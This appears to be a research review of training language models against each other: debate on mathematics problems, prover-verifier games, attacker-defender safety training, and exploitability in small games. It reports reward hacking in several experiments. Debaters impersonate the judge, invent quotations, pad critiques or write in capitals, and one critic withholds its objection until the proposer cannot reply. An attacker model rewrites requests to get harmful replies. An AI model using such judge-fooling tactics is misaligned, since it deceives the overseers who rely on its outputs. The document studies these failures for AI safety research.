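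In subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, a developer can still check results against them. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges' verdicts this way, and the same questions could show whether a trained attacker wins by exposing real errors. They warn that good judgement in these subjects may not carry over to others. Likewise, an attacker that reliably finds mistakes in proofs may miss a misleading argument about which experiment to run next.

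## What language models trained against each other have done

Competition mathematics suits debate experiments because every problem has a known answer. Researchers can keep the answers out of training and use them afterwards to check whether the debaters learned to tell the truth. Most experiments that train language models against each other report accuracy against known answers or how often an attack succeeds, and only a few measure how far the models are from equilibrium.

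### Debate over mathematics problems

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply another's rewards. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct, voting eight times on each debate. Alice's reward r is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. Both debaters run on the same weights, but each has its own prompt and private reasoning. The judge's weights never change, and none of the models is given the correct answers.

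For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone on the judge's verdicts, and also trained her directly on the true answers. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers only once, whereas they pooled four debate runs and three judge-only runs. If that single run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been about 37% or 57%.

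Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained on the judge alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included them. A developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

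To test whether the players had stopped improving, the researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in one training run. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. Players who circle an equilibrium keep gaining against slightly older opponents, so this is reasonable evidence against fast cycling. But the researchers compared only policies from that run, so they would have missed a strong critique that never came up in training.

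Bob also learned to fool the judge. The judge favoured long critiques, so in early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed during these runs. The team therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could still reason privately at any length. Even with a limit, he sometimes wrote in bold type and capital letters, or objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem.

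### Stalled training, or the equilibrium of a flawed game?

The collapse without a length limit doesn't appear to be a failure to optimise. Bob's reward can't exceed 1, so if he wins almost every debate, he has almost nothing to gain from any other policy. His policy must therefore be close to a best response, which a developer can rarely establish from rewards alone. Whether or not Alice was also close to one, better training would have given Bob no incentive to abandon his policy.

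An example shows how this harms accuracy. Suppose that after short critiques, the judge accepts 90% of Alice's correct answers and 30% of her wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers her average payoff by 0.6. If long critiques make the judge accept only 3% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, a wrong answer lowers it by 0.02. If exploitability is 0.01, the bound given earlier limits her error rate on problems she can solve to 1.7% with short critiques and 50% with long ones.

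The plateau in the main runs is harder to explain. Accuracy stopped 2.6 points short of what the same model reached with the true answers. A flawed judge could account for this gap even if both debaters played optimally, but training may also have stalled. Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles share weights and may interfere with each other's learning. The researchers had also cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable.

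In a further, inconclusive experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the help of the true answers. Bob learned fairly well when he only had to classify her answers as right or wrong, but he improved slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could therefore recognise errors that he had trouble getting the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Noisy verdicts would slow the approach to equilibrium, whereas a stubborn judge would change where the equilibrium is.

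Freezing each debater in turn at the plateau could help separate the two explanations. If strong new opponents gained nothing against either one, the game itself would be the more likely cause of the remaining errors.

The evidence that the rules matter is clearer for a much weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. When the researchers let Alice reply to the critique, she was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. But her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

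Other results suggest that the debaters followed their payoffs more than their instructions. Training led Bob to the same hostile critiques whether he was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to argue against Alice. When Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. These results would be expected if the payoffs determine where training ends up, although Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a relatively mild test.

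Bob's dishonesty also follows from the rules. He earns more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, so when she is right, he can gain only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer and accept that he may lie, because the developer would deploy only Alice's opening answer. They worry more about the length limit, which may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

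### Critics that mislead, and critics that need no training

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment that had more trouble. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems in a standard mathematics dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In their longer protocol, a proposer gives a solution, a critic argues against it, the proposer replies, and the critic gives the final response.

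After about 50 training steps, the judge in this protocol became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with the proposer at first and then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. With a stronger judge, the same behaviour developed more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution and always give the critic the last word, and they expect similar behaviour from other models. Their result supports the view that debaters can get better at a game even as the judge's verdicts become less accurate.

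Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weaker judge it ended between the accuracies reached by training on the judge alone and by training on true answers. Accuracy can rise even if correct solutions usually lose, because the policy gradient depends on how much more often they win than wrong ones do. A harsh critic narrows that difference, which weakens the pressure towards correct answers, but the pressure reverses only if wrong answers start to win more often than correct ones.

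The comparison comes from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the judge-only baseline's. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the dataset. They think this led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens, which makes the setting less realistic.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* questions whether the critic needs any training. Without updating any weights, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. They then simulated a stronger proposer by favouring solutions with high scores, and a stronger critic by favouring critiques that lowered those scores. Adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming and formal proof problems, but strengthening the critic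 made no clear difference to accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the error margins were too wide to rule out a small benefit.

In DeepMind's early runs, by contrast, training Alice against a frozen critic did no better than training her on the judge alone. The difference in method may explain the different results. Arcadia Alignment chose among 50 existing solutions to one problem, and it acknowledges that this method can't capture learning across questions. Long training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, and if the critic never changes, the trick has time to spread through the proposer's answers.

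### A prover that barely moved

The theory of prover-estimator debate predicts more specifically that a prover with stable arguments will rarely lie when play is near a Stackelberg equilibrium. Guan and Hou tested the protocol on questions about long passages of text, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. More capable models checked the final claims. Guan and Hou found no reliable improvement and concluded that "incentives do not translate into learnable equilibria" under gradient-based training.

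Guan and Hou's data support a weaker conclusion. The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy, which measures how much its output probabilities have changed, stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate its probabilities were close to 0.5 at every level.

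Guan and Hou write that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, but a flat KL divergence suggests that the prover kept its original strategy. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so a run of 100 iterations gave it at most 20 updates, each with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the prover hardly changed, the runs can't show where training leads. They would be evidence about the equilibrium assumption if the prover had learned to exploit the estimator and then cycled, or had settled on a lie that increased its reward.

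Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and too little computing power among their limitations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. The sub-claims were often unrelated to the claim they were supposed to support, which made the rewards noisy. The protocol may well be hard for small models to learn, but that is a different finding from a failure to converge.

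The experiment also changed the estimator's payoff, which in the theory is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the checkers' verdicts about each sub-claim, penalising the squared difference between its probability and the verdict. This training does not reward the estimator for exploiting the prover, so even if it had succeeded, it would not have tested the original game.

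A better test would first show that the models can learn something in this setup. Guan and Hou propose a sensible order: make the final verdicts reliable, train the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, train the prover against a frozen estimator, and then train both together. If the prover learned well against the frozen estimator and failed only in the last stage, that would be much stronger evidence that the game caused the failure.

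### Earlier training games

A 2023 experiment with trained debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. In the setup used in this line of research, as described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, which the system verifies.

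Each debater was assigned an answer and had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The experiment tested whether judges reach better verdicts when both sides argue more skilfully. Because the answers were assigned, it could not show whether training leads a debater to prefer the truth. DeepMind's experiment and the one by Wells and colleagues let the first player choose its answer, so they come closer to testing the prediction that Irving and colleagues made.

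Another line of work trains the judge as well. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed *prover-verifier games*, in which a powerful prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is true, and the verifier tries to decide correctly. They showed that whether the game has equilibria with a reliable verifier depends on who moves first. They then trained small networks on two algorithmic tasks, froze the verifier, and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier remained reliable. Because this test attacks a fixed policy, it gives some evidence about exploitability as well as accuracy.

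In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models against each other on school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then trained provers to write solutions it would accept, with "helpful" provers writing correct ones and "sneaky" provers writing wrong ones. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful provers became more accurate, and people given little time judged those provers' solutions more accurately.

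The verifiers in both experiments learned from true answers, so their designers could correct a weakness after a prover had exposed it. DeepMind's judge was fixed and had no true answers to learn from. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but it also means the judge's weaknesses remain however long the debaters train.

### Attackers and defenders

Researchers also use self-play to make language models refuse harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests to get harmful replies, and the defender answers them. Another model scores the replies. Some of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

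Their main theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always gets a reward of 0. The defender can refuse every time, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt gave it an average reward below 0, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

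The same reasoning extends to approximate equilibria. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, the defender averages at least −ε, and no prompt can bring its average reward below −2ε. This bound covers every prompt the attacker can send, whereas the guarantees for debate are averages over questions. But a defender can satisfy the theorem and still reply harmfully to some prompt 40% of the time, since it averages 0.2 on that prompt if a harmful reply earns −1 and a helpful one earns +1. The theorem also assumes that the two players' rewards cancel out, and in training they don't always, because the rewards include terms for formatting and for preserving a request's original intent.

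Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. In their main results, they report how often existing attacks succeed but do not estimate the distance from equilibrium. Training clearly helped. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it lowered the success rate of an attack that repeatedly revises a single prompt from 21.8% to 10.8%, and that of an attack that plans over several turns from 76% to 66%. The game has only one exchange, so the theorem does not cover the second attack, but it does cover the kind of prompt used in the first. Unless the training judge would have rated the model's replies to the first attack's successful prompts as safe, the defender had not reached the theorem's equilibrium.

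Liu and colleagues could have made a more direct measurement by training an attacker against their final defender, as they did against a fixed defender for their baseline. This would have given a lower bound on the final defender's exploitability. At a much larger scale, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that later attackers were generally better than earlier ones against all versions of a defender. This suggests progress rather than cycling, though Wallace and colleagues consider robustness far from solved.

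### Games with a known equilibrium

Language models' play can be measured exactly in games small enough to solve. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trained two models on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and reported an "exploit" score for each. The Gemma model's score reached zero after training on examples of good play and stayed there during reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's score reached zero at step 75 but had risen to 0.847 by the end, which the paper attributes to the policy drifting too far from its reference model.

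The Gemma result suggests that a language model can represent an equilibrium strategy that mixes moves at random, but the model learned that strategy through imitation rather than self-play. The Qwen model had a good policy at step 75 but moved away from it with more training. Developers who can't measure exploitability wouldn't know to keep the earlier version.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability as the training reward. The model reads a payoff table and proposes strategies for both players. The strategies' combined exploitability is divided by twice the range of payoffs in the table, and the reward is 1 minus the result. In matching pennies, if the model proposes 60% heads for both players, the combined exploitability is 0.4, the range is 2 and the reward is 0.9. This gives the model a fixed target,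 as in ordinary training. But the developer has to be able to calculate best responses, so the method can't be used for debate.

The paper also considered scoring each response as both players in self-play, and found that the gradients cancel because whatever a response gains in one role of a zero-sum game, it loses in the other. A related problem can arise when each response is scored in only one role. Suppose Bob wins 90% of debates. The average reward over both roles is 0.5, so if training compares every reward with that average, it reinforces most of Bob's moves and discourages most of Alice's, regardless of quality. Liu et al. and Wells et al. avoid this by comparing each reward with the average for the same role.

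*SPIRAL* (2025) uses a similar correction to train language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Its main result is an improvement of up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks. That is a good reason to use self-play, but playing a game can improve a model's reasoning without bringing its play close to the game's equilibrium.

### Predictions and outcomes

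The table compares what each game's equilibrium should look like with what the trained models did. An attack on a frozen player counts as a partial measurement.

| Experiment | Equilibrium predicted | Outcome | Exploitability measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, debate on mathematics | Correct answers from Alice, if the judge is good enough | Accuracy levelled off at about 75%; Bob misled the judge unless his critiques were short | No; they matched nearby versions from one run |
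| Wells and colleagues, debate on mathematics | Correct answers from the proposer, if the judge is good enough | Accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge | No |
| Guan and Hou, prover-estimator debate | A prover that rarely lies | Little sign that either model learned | No |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael, debate on reading comprehension | None about honesty, since debaters had assigned sides | Judges became more accurate | No |
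| Anil and colleagues, prover-verifier games | A verifier that a dishonest prover can't fool | The verifier withstood messages optimised to fool it | Partly, by attacking a frozen verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier games | A verifier that accepts only correct solutions | The verifier became harder to fool | Partly, by training new provers against each verifier |
| Liu and colleagues, attacker and defender | Safe replies to every prompt | Attacks succeeded less often but still worked | Not in the main results; they tested existing attacks |
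| *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Kuhn poker | A known mixed strategy | One model stayed at zero exploitability; the other reached it and drifted away | Yes, by the paper's own score |
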